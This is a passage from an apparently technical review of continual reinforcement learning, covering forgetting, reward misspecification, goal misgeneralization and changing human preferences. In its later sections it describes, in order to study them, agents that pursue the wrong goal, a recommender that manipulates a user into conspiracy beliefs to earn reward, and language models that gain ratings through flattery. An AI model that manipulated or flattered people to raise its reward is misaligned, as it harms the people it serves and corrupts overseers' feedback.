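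The baseline learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, which is wrong for both tasks. This makes sense if the penalty grows with the square of the angle, as in the standard version. The penalty at 0° is then 90² = 8,100 on each task, while the penalty at +90° is zero on one task and 180² = 32,400 on the other, an average of 16,200. OWL performed almost as well as two separately trained agents when it was given the task's identity, and nearly matched that result when it had to choose the head itself. Because the pendulum gives a reward at every step, the wrong head makes errors almost immediately.

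The other experiments used MiniGrid, a set of small mazes that the agent sees only in part and where it gets a reward only at the goal. Each task was a fixed maze with one wall that had an opening. The agent's first view can look the same in two mazes, but the walls and openings are in different places, so these tasks differ in more than their rewards. The bandit can also use these differences before the agent reaches the goal.

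After three rounds of training on three mazes, OWL's median success rate was 1.00 when it knew the task and 0.86 when the bandit chose the head. The replay baseline's median was 0.00, although its upper quartile was 1.00, so it didn't always fail. Kessler and colleagues then tried two sets of five tasks. One set had five single-wall mazes, and the other replaced two of them with mazes from a different family, DoorKey. The median success rates were:

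| Method | Five single-wall mazes | Three single-wall, two DoorKey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay, one head | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, knows the task | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, bandit chooses | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL without EWC, knows the task | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| OWL without EWC, bandit chooses | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Full Rehearsal | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Full Rehearsal keeps a separate head and replay buffer for each task, and spends about a quarter of its updates on old tasks. It did better than OWL, so replay itself did not cause the baseline's failure. The baseline's buffer was large enough to hold data from all five tasks, but a single head had to fit them all. Replay seems to work very well here once each stored step trains the head for its own task. Kessler and colleagues treat Full Rehearsal as an upper bound because its storage grows with every task.

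The evidence for the bandit is weaker than the evidence for separate heads. Choosing a head at random at every step also worked fairly well, perhaps because several heads can find the goal once the agent is close to it. The bandit beat random choice on the single-wall mazes with a p-value of 0.06, which the paper calls significant although it misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. The difference on the mixed set was not significant. Choosing the head that predicted the highest value failed. This method should fail in the corridor too, because both heads predict 0.9 from the middle cell whatever the task.

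Prediction errors can also lead the bandit to choose the wrong head if the tasks have different kinds of reward. A head trained on rare rewards may make small errors because it usually predicts values near zero, and OWL would then choose it too often. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge this and say they picked tasks with comparable errors.

OWL also has to be told during training when the task changes, so that it can apply EWC and empty the buffer, and when an old task returns, so that it can go back to the right head. It infers the task only at test time, and only from among those it has trained on. Pan and colleagues note that most continual reinforcement-learning methods assume clear boundaries between tasks. *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to remove that assumption by using statistical tests to label stretches of experience while the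 agent learns.

### Forgetting without a neural network

An agent can forget even without shared weights when its tasks share the same states, because a Q-table protects an old task only if the new one uses different entries. The corridor's Q-table has one entry for moving left from the cell next to the left end. Training on task A sets this entry to 1. In task B, the same move brings no reward, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the entry falls below 0.1 after 22 tries.

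Graham (2023) studied forgetting in such tables in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis that appeared online in August 2026. The agent had to find the shortest route from the westernmost node of a network to the easternmost. The second task kept the goal but changed some of the connections, so the dynamics differed and the reward did not. Nodes and exits kept their labels where possible, so the agent updated many of the same table entries. It trained for 2,500 episodes on each task and then returned to the first. Over 100 trials at each of three network sizes, the change in the number of steps it needed on the first task ranged from very little to several thousand.

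Graham found no statistically significant independent effect of task similarity on forgetting. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for both very similar and very different tasks, but there was no clear pattern in the largest. Earlier work on neural networks had found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity.

This small study had noisy measurements and doesn't rule out an effect. Very few task pairs were extremely similar or extremely different, and the similarity measure was indirect. The study measured forgetting as the absolute difference in steps, so an improvement on the first task would also count as forgetting. The test probably added a lot of noise, because the agent chose its actions partly at random. With the thesis's settings, even an agent with a perfect table would choose the correct exit only about 1.3 times as often as turning back when it was at a node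 20 steps from the goal, so two tests of the same table could give very different step counts.

### Noticing from rewards that the goal has changed

Recent work has looked at agents that must detect a new goal themselves. De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, test MORPHIN, a version of Q-learning, on a 9 × 9 grid where the goal jumps between opposite corners every 300 episodes. MORPHIN tracks the total reward per episode and signals a change when the reward's accumulated deviation from its running average passes a threshold. It then returns to random exploration, which it gradually reduces. It also learns faster when its prediction errors are large.

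On average over 1,000 runs, MORPHIN needed 136 episodes to settle on a good route after the first change, 175 after the second and 168 after the third. Ordinary Q-learning needed 256 after the first change and didn't settle within 300 episodes after the later ones. Over the whole run, MORPHIN took 23,292 steps and ordinary Q-learning took 40,684, about 1.7 times as many. The comparison somewhat favors MORPHIN, because the ordinary agent had mostly stopped exploring before the first change and nothing made it start again.

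The second change returned the goal to its original corner, and MORPHIN took longer to relearn that route than it had taken to learn the new one. De la Rosa and colleagues report that its table still held high values around both corners at the end, but these evidently didn't speed up relearning. MORPHIN detects that something has changed but doesn't identify a goal it has encountered before.

The alarm can also miss changes. In a simulation of traffic lights, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic but missed a later decrease, because the new rewards were within the range of earlier ones. An alarm based on reward also can't detect a new goal if the reward doesn't change, as with the warehouse robot's outdated reward function.

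*SPIRE* (Jia, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to recognize old situations as well as detect new ones. In one test, the agent steers a point toward a target it can't see, and the target changes several times before returning to its first position. Every trial starts from the same resting state. When the agent suspects a change, it pushes a little in each direction for up to 24 steps and records how the reward changes. It compares this pattern with the ones it has stored, then reuses the matching controller or, if none matches, starts a new one.

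When the first situation returned in this and two other control problems, SPIRE used its original controller for 98.3% of the steps. In the steering test, it scored 0.864 just after the return, compared with 0.577 for a version with a single controller. But a simple recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and also received the rewards, lost only 8.5% of its earlier score at that point and later surpassed it. So an agent may not always need separate controllers if its network has memory and receives the rewards.

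An agent doesn't have to relearn when its goal changes if it has already learned how to pursue many possible goals. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that has practiced in an environment without any particular reward. The model describes each state by a list of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In the corridor, the features could be "at the left end" and "at the right end", with weights (1, 0) for task A and (0, 1) for task B. The model already has a policy for any set of weights, so the agent only has to estimate the weights, which it does by regression on the rewards it receives. Meanwhile, it favors behavior that would earn a high reward under some set of weights that fits the data so far. On simulated walking and running tasks, within five episodes it matched an agent that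 was given the reward function. Switching goals can't erase a skill, because the model doesn't change.

The estimate of the weights can go out of date, though. When Rupf and colleagues gradually changed a simulated walker's target speed, the basic method struggled to keep up because it counted old rewards as much as new ones. It followed the target better when older rewards counted for less, but if their influence fell too steeply with age, the agent stayed uncertain and could settle on poor behavior. Counting older rewards for less also works poorly when goals come back. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that experience that misleads an agent after a change can become useful again when the old conditions return.

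## A parking agent: three algorithms and a reward that stopped fitting

Forgetting and a badly fitting reward both caused problems in one set of experiments with a simulated parking car. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to park in four kinds of space: perpendicular, diagonal at 25°, diagonal at 50°, and parallel. The tasks differ only in the angle of the spaces. An episode ends when the car parks, crashes or runs out of time.

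The agents learned the tasks in that order, training for 500,000 steps on each. The team chose the reward function and the training settings, such as the learning rate, to suit perpendicular parking and kept them for the other three tasks. This puts the team in the position of a designer who doesn't know what the agent will need to learn later.

Unlike the corridor agent, a parking agent can normally tell its tasks apart, because in the default environment it observes the position and heading of its goal (Farama Foundation, *Source code for highway_env.envs.parking_env*).

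### PPO, SAC and Drama

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an on-policy method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round, the agent collects data with its current policy, makes several passes over them and then discards them. For each action it estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. It then maximizes the average of

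min[uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A],

where u is the action's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. With ε = 0.2, the clip function limits u to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.5, the agent gains nothing in that round by raising it above 0.6.

Clipping keeps training stable, but it doesn't protect old skills, because each round starts from the latest policy. If a new task makes an old action look bad, the action's probability can fall from 0.5 to 0.4 in one round and to about 0.05 after ten rounds.

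OWL used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) for continuous actions. SAC is off-policy and, like DQN, trains on random batches from a replay buffer. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (*Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018) designed it to maximize the sum over time of r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy of the policy (a measure of its randomness), and α sets the weight of the entropy. The agent therefore keeps exploring while it learns.

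Drama is model-based, which means that it learns to simulate its environment. Wang, Dusparic and colleagues (2024), in *Drama*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The agent acts and stores its experience in a replay buffer.
2. A "world model" learns from the buffer to predict the next observation, the reward and whether the episode ends.
3. Starting from stored experience, the world model simulates what would follow from the policy's actions.
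4. The policy trains on this simulated experience.

In the parking study, the policy in step 4 learns with PPO. One might expect Drama to retain skills well, because a car moves the same way whatever the angle of the parking space, so one world model could work for all four tasks.

### What the agents retained

When each agent trained on a single task, SAC and Drama learned faster than PPO, and all three did poorly at parallel parking. When the agents trained on the tasks in sequence, learning perpendicular parking slightly improved their success in the 25° spaces, which they had not yet tried.

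PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking as soon as they switched to the 25° spaces. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million, halfway through the 50° task. These results are averages of five runs each for PPO and SAC and only three for Drama, which is probably enough to trust such a large collapse, but not to say exactly when SAC's decline began.

Nolle and colleagues attribute SAC's retention to this buffer, which keeps only the latest million steps. Its contents would have changed like this:

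| Training step | Perpendicular | 25° diagonal | 50° diagonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 (buffer half full) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1,250,000 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1,500,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

During the 25° task, SAC was in effect training on two tasks together. It began to forget perpendicular parking while a quarter of its buffer still came from that task, although smaller shares had been enough to prevent forgetting with CLEAR in the mazes. That quarter came from the end of perpendicular training, when the agent mostly parked well, so it may have contained too few mistakes to learn from. SAC also lacks CLEAR's cloning losses.

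The parking study didn't vary the buffer size, which would have tested this explanation directly. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) varied it for DreamerV2, another model-based agent, on three maze tasks. The agent did worse with buffers of 10,000 or 100,000 steps than with larger ones. With buffers of 100,000 and 1 million steps, reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of all experience so far, reduced forgetting. *ARROW* (2026) splits its buffer equally between the newest experience and a reservoir sample.

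Off-policy learning alone doesn't prevent forgetting. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) trained SAC on a sequence of 20 robot-arm tasks and emptied its replay buffer at every switch. Success rates fell by an average of 0.73 between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence. When the agent kept all its old data, the drop was only 0.07, but the agent had learned little to begin with, and its final success rate averaged 0.12. The parking agent may have avoided this because its tasks share one reward function, so it didn't face the differences in reward scale that Zhang and colleagues blamed for a similar failure.

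### Why Drama forgot

Drama's rapid forgetting is harder to explain, because Drama also has a replay buffer. Nolle and colleagues suggest that its world model may carry over between tasks while its policy remains specific to one task.

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) found this pattern in DreamerV3, a related agent that learned four small maze tasks and kept all its experience. At the end, the world model still detected success on the old tasks about as well as it had just after learning them. But the policy's score on one task had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in the three runs.

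Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, using simulated experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't reliably restore the lost skill in any of the three runs. Imitating the best quarter of the simulated attempts restored it in all three, without any new steps in the real maze. The world model had therefore kept enough information to recover the skill. When the agent rehearsed old tasks in this way throughout training, its average score on the vulnerable task was 0.82, versus 0.68 when it imitated successful episodes from the buffer.

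This supports the explanation for Drama, although it comes from three runs of a different agent. The forgetting was also milder, since DreamerV3 retained the other three tasks.

Drama's sampling rule may also have contributed, though the parking study didn't test this. The world model trains mostly on the stored steps it has used least, and each extra use divides a step's chance of selection by about 2.7. After a switch, an old step with five more uses than a new one has less than 1% of the new one's chance. Old experience can therefore remain in the buffer but hardly affect training.

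### Changing the order of the tasks

When Nolle and colleagues picked a task at random for every episode, over 2 million steps in total, each of the three agents did about as well on each of the four tasks as when it had trained on that task alone. The agents therefore had the capacity for all four tasks, and their losses in the sequence came from training on one task after another. But mixing the tasks this way requires the designer to know them all beforehand, and it didn't solve parallel parking, which the agents hadn't mastered even when they trained on it alone.

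Reversing the sequence made later learning worse. After starting with parallel parking, the agents reached lower success rates on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks than when they trained on each alone. An earlier study of PPO, *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nolle, Cusack and colleagues, 2025), found that an agent learned none of the four tasks in this order.

The earlier study also identified which of the network's first-layer weights mattered for each task. These weights differed between tasks when the agent learned each task separately. When it learned them in the original order, the weights overlapped much more and matched those for perpendicular parking. This overlap could be useful transfer, but the result from the reversed order suggests that an agent may also keep relying on what it learned first when that suits the later tasks poorly.

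### Elastic Weight Consolidation

PPO can't easily use replay because its updates assume data from the current policy. (CLEAR gets around this with V-Trace.) Nolle and colleagues instead tried to protect PPO with Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, EWC trains on task B with the loss

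L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², summed over all weights i.

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, and θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of task A. Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered for A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value and is stiffer for weights that mattered more.

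Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to its weights. For a policy, Fᵢ is the average of [∂ ln π(a|s)/∂θᵢ]² over the old task's states and the actions the policy takes there. If changing a weight barely affects those probabilities, Fᵢ is near zero and the weight can change freely. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² approximates KL(old‖present) on the old task's states. EWC therefore resembles CLEAR's policy cloning but doesn't need to store the states.

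Ignoring those interactions can hurt performance on both tasks. In the two-weight model, both weights mattered equally for task A, so F is 1 for each (using half the squared error as the loss). With λ = 1, training on B ends at the weights (0.5, 1), which give 1.5 instead of 2 on A and 0.5 instead of 0 on B. With λ = 9, it ends at (0.9, 1), which nearly preserve performance on A but barely improve it on B. EWC never reaches (0, 2), which solves both tasks, because its penalty doesn't account for the fact that a rise in one weight can make up for a fall in the other.

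Kirkpatrick and colleagues had more success with EWC. They tested it on sets of ten Atari games, where an agent with EWC learned to play several games and an agent without it never learned more than one. But the EWC agent also had a separate replay buffer for each game it recognized and a small number of game-specific weights.

For the parking agent, Nolle and colleagues used a version of EWC that keeps one running total of F and multiplies the old total by γ whenever it adds a new task. They also measured forward transfer, which compares the agent's success on a task just before training on it with an untrained network's success on the same task.

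| λ | γ | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No EWC | – | 0.058 | −0.904 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.067 | −0.818 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.062 | −0.813 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.031 | −0.820 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.062 | −0.764 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.062 | −0.773 |

Without EWC, success on the first three tasks fell by an average of 0.904. No task can fall by more than 1, so even 50° parking must have dropped by at least 0.71 while PPO was training on parallel parking, which it never mastered. With the best EWC setting, the average drop was still 0.764.

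Raising λ from 0.5 to 10 hardly changed forgetting but halved forward transfer. Nolle and colleagues think the stronger penalty may have made new tasks harder to learn. The values of λ span only a factor of 20, though, and a much stronger penalty might have preserved more of the old skills but weakened new ones.

### The reward that didn't fit parallel parking

Forgetting can't explain the trouble with parallel parking, because the agents did poorly at it even when they trained on nothing else. Nolle and colleagues extended PPO's training to 1 million steps, but success leveled off at around 60%. They also tuned its training settings for parallel parking, but none reached 100%.

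The reward function was part of the problem. It gives a higher reward the closer the car's state is to the goal state, with a penalty for collisions. Because the state includes the car's heading, a car facing the opposite way gets a lower reward even if it is exactly in the space. For parallel parking, either direction should count equally, but the agent could earn the full reward only by turning the car through 180°, which made the task harder. The same reward had worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking, presumably because a car that drives straight into such a space ends up facing the right way.

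The team reworked the environment's default reward for its study, but the default shows roughly how large the penalty can be. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* defines it as a weighted distance between the car's state and the goal state, with the heading represented by its cosine and sine. Under the default weights, a car in exactly the right place but facing backward scores −0.2, the same as a car that faces the right way but is 4 meters, or one parking space, to the side.

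The default code also uses this score to decide whether an episode was a success, with a threshold of −0.12, so it would record the backward car as a failure. If the parking study's test worked the same way, some of the failures behind the 60% figure may have been cars that had parked properly.

Nolle and colleagues then changed the reward so that facing either way along the space earned the same amount. With the old training settings, success remained low. In recordings, the car drove up to the space and stopped next to it. PPO learned to park only after further tuning, which included different learning rates, more data per round and larger batches. Nolle and colleagues had also mentioned longer training in the 2025 paper.

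| Reward | Training settings | Result on parallel parking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original, with longer training | About 60% success |
| Original | Tuned for parallel parking | Never reached 100% |
| Corrected | Original | Low success; the car stopped beside the space |
| Corrected | Tuned for parallel parking | Learned the task |

The original reward ranked a well-parked car too low, and better training settings can't change that. The agent stopped beside the space for a different reason. The corrected reward is still higher in the space than next to it, so the agent was failing to learn the behavior with the higher reward. Perhaps it avoided the final maneuver because that risked a collision. Tuning the training settings fixed the problem of stopping beside the space.

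A search that finds no good settings for the original reward doesn't prove that none exist. But the heading penalty gives a clear reason for the failure, and the task became learnable once that penalty was removed.

Replay and EWC couldn't have corrected the reward. Backward transfer wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it leaves out the last task, which is parallel parking in the main sequence.

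The faulty reward may also have distorted the reversed sequence, in which the agents spent their first 500,000 steps on parallel parking. Nolle and colleagues suggest that this early task biased later learning. Repeating the sequence with the corrected reward would show how much of the bias came from the faulty one.

### PPO and SAC on robot-arm tasks

The parking results favor off-policy learning, but a comparison with more runs found less forgetting in PPO than in SAC. In *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues (2025) trained both algorithms on five robot-arm tasks, such as closing a window and turning off a faucet. They used a setup similar to Continual World's, with 1 million steps per task, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

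They also tried each algorithm with three kinds of protection. Besides EWC, these were L2, which pulls all weights equally toward their old values, and PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes it. Adding the reported forgetting to the final success rate gives the average success right after training on each task:

| Method | PPO, right after training | PPO, at the end | SAC, right after training | SAC, at the end |
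| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 0.435 | 0.164 | 0.976 | 0.212 |
| L2 | 0.332 | 0.348 | 0.711 | 0.639 |
| EWC | 0.390 | 0.375 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| PackNet | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.831 | 0.842 |

Without protection against forgetting, PPO's success rate fell by 0.271 and SAC's by 0.764. Much of this gap arises because PPO had learned less to begin with. The losses are much closer as a share of what each had learned, at 62% for PPO and 78% for SAC. SAC also finished with a higher success rate than PPO under every method.

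SAC may have forgotten so much more here than in the parking study because the parking agent kept its buffer. Continual World empties SAC's buffer at every switch, and if Dziarmaga and colleagues did the same, their agent had no old experience to train on.

EWC also worked much better here, reducing PPO's forgetting to 0.015. This may be partly because Continual World gives each task its own output layer, which leaves less for EWC to protect. PPO forgot noticeably more than SAC only with PackNet, which removes weights to make room for later tasks and then has to retrain the ones that remain. Dziarmaga and colleagues suspect that SAC could use its replay buffer for this retraining, while PPO is poorly suited to taking many steps on the same data.

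The evidence on whether on-policy learning reduces forgetting in small agents trained from scratch is mixed. PPO forgot sooner than SAC when SAC could still train on its old data, but forgot less than SAC when SAC probably couldn't. PPO and SAC also differ in their objectives and in how quickly they learn, so neither study isolates the effect of using on-policy data.

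## Reward functions used outside the environment they were written for

Nolle and colleagues wrote their parking reward for perpendicular spaces, and its heading penalty became a problem only in parallel ones. Designers generally check a reward function by watching what the agent does in the situations they have in mind, and keep the function if the agent behaves well. But the function also assigns rewards in situations that nobody checked, where a high reward may have little to do with what the designer wants. The function specifies the task only implicitly, because it depends on an unwritten assumption about where the agent will work.

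*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that takes into account the environment its designer had in mind when writing the reward function. In the paper's main example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think to penalize lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

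### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the reward Alice intended. They assume that she chose it because it leads to good behavior in the training environment. The reward for a route is a weighted sum w·φ, where φ lists the route's features, such as its number of steps and grass cells, and w gives their weights. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a guess at the weights she intended, and φ̃ the average features of the behavior that w̃ produces in the training environment. The probability that she would write w̃ is then

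P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each guess:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the guess's prior probability, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions Alice could have written.

Suppose Alice could have written only two reward functions. One penalizes grass and produces an 8-step detour on dirt. The other ignores grass and produces a direct 4-step route, all on grass. Alice wrote the one with the penalty. If each step costs her 1 and each grass cell a further 2, the detour is worth −8 to her and the direct route −12. With β = 1, she would choose the reward function with the penalty with probability e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹²), or about 0.98. If she didn't mind grass, the direct route would be worth −4 and that probability would be about 0.02. With equal priors, the robot can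 be 98% sure that she minds grass.

The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw Alice's function, though. The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero for every possible behavior, and the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). A robot that took the function literally would instead treat the missing penalty as a decision that lava is harmless.

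### Planning for the worst case

The robot now has many plausible reward functions and has to choose one route. Maximizing the average reward over all of them would waste this information, because it gives the same result as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights and choose the route ξ whose worst case is best:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [min over w of w·φ(ξ)].

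Suppose each step gives a reward of −1. A direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes 8 steps and avoids lava. If the sampled lava weights are −10, 0 and 10, the direct route's total reward is −14, −4 or 6, and the detour's is always −8. The direct route has the better average (−4), but the detour has the better worst case.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change the chosen route. The team got the best results by measuring features relative to their average in training. Taking the minimum reward separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole route. The team suspects this is because a small sample of weights rarely includes a single set that is worst for every terrain.

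"Inverse Reward Design" compared a literal robot, which maximized the reward as written, with a cautious one, which avoided terrain whose intended reward was uncertain. Both were tested in a grid world called Lavaland, where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test maps included 5% lava. When each terrain, including lava, had its own feature, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava and the literal one did not. The cautious robot also entered lava less often when the robots had two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target.

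In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a reward to these numbers using 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. The results were about as good as in the easy version. But when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target, both robots did much worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

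Even when the method works, a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would walk around an unexpected pot of gold. The robot must know which environment the designer had in mind, and the intended reward must be among those it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the written reward linear but allows any set of intended rewards for which Bayesian inference is feasible. The original model also treats the designer's errors as random, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

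*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the written reward as an approximation of an unknown true one. It assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's choice of written reward doesn't depend on the environment the agent ends up in. This assumption fits Alice's case, since she wrote her function without knowing about the lava.

The same reasoning applies to the warehouse robot whose vans moved from door 3 to door 5. While the vans were at door 3, "deliver to door 3" and "deliver to the vans" produced the same behavior, so the robot should consider both goals. Worst-case planning gives it no reason to prefer either door, because each earns no reward under one of the two readings. The robot would have to ask which goal was meant, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be a key use of their method.

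### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization in their 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent competently pursues a goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, which *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another game, agents had to open chests with keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed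 the ratio, the agents collected every key, although they could use only half of them.

One way to tell whether the reward function is faulty or the agent has learned the wrong goal is to score the bad behavior with the written function. Alice's function gives her robot no penalty for driving through lava, so the function is at fault. The CoinRun agent gets no reward for running past the coin, so its reward function is right and the agent has learned something else. The agent hasn't forgotten anything either, since it did no further training between the old levels and the new ones.

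*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their worst expected regret instead of maximizing their average return. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the right loses only 0.001 on average, so training on average return may never correct it, but its regret in that level is 1. The paper proves that approximately maximizing average return can produce the wrong goal, while approximately minimizing the worst expected regret can't. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find the minimax policy. The method could not have helped Alice, because her training environment had no lava and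 crossing lava would have caused no regret under her reward function.

### When people's goals change

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice's intention stays the same and only her formula is incomplete. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, a user with health problems tells an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow, and the assistant may be able to influence what she wants.

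To model this, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process with a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the transition function is

p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and the reward is R_θ(s, a, s′). An action can therefore change the person's standards as well as the world, and the same event can earn different rewards under different values of θ.

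In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

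Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have. Adding θ to the agent's observations doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A task label was enough in the corridor because it determined which end was right, but here the agent can observe Bob's state exactly, and that doesn't determine which of his possible reward functions it should optimize.

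The paper compares eight objectives and finds a cost in each:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences and leave the person unhappy |
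| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and still allows influence that pays off at once |
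| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still favor influence away from itself |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person must be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

An agent that uses the initial reward gains nothing by changing how it is scored, but it may act against what a person later wants. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, although he would then rate every step at −10.

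Several existing methods resemble objectives in the table. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time have an objective close to real-time reward. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The model can therefore get a higher rating by winning the rater over, for instance with flattery.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. Converting Bob benefits the system only from the third step, so a system that plans one step ahead wouldn't do it. But clickbait brings clicks at once and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system chooses it and a more far-sighted one avoids it.

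These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how people move between them, and that "doing nothing" is well defined. The paper points out that having to learn the reward functions would only add to the difficulty, since the conflict remains even when they are all known.

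*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this work and argues that alignment is underdetermined until someone specifies which of a person's evolving preferences count. It proposes including how people's evaluations change in the alignment target. This seems only to move the difficult choice, because someone still has to decide which kinds of change are acceptable.

### A delivery robot and a closed dock

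When a company closes a loading dock, it is usually clear whose wishes count, but a standard forgetting score doesn't take the closure into account. Suppose a delivery robot learns to reach dock A with a success rate of 0.95, then learns to reach dock B, and its success rate at dock A falls to 0.05. Backward transfer is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, whether or not dock A is still open.

If the company will use dock A again, the robot has lost a skill it needs, but if the dock has closed for good, the robot has correctly updated, since nobody wants parcels there. The score is −0.90 in both cases because it still uses dock A's old reward function. The score also doesn't show why the performance changed. Even if dock A has closed, training on dock B could have overwritten the route to it by accident, and the closure would only make that loss harmless.

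A score near zero could even be a bad sign if the orders look the same, as in the corridor. A robot that still reaches dock A 95% of the time is then taking parcels to a closed dock. If every order names its dock, the robot can keep both skills and use the right one.

Judging the loss requires knowing how often the robot will need dock A. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation, as the objective for continual learning. By this standard, forgetting information that never becomes relevant again is not catastrophic.

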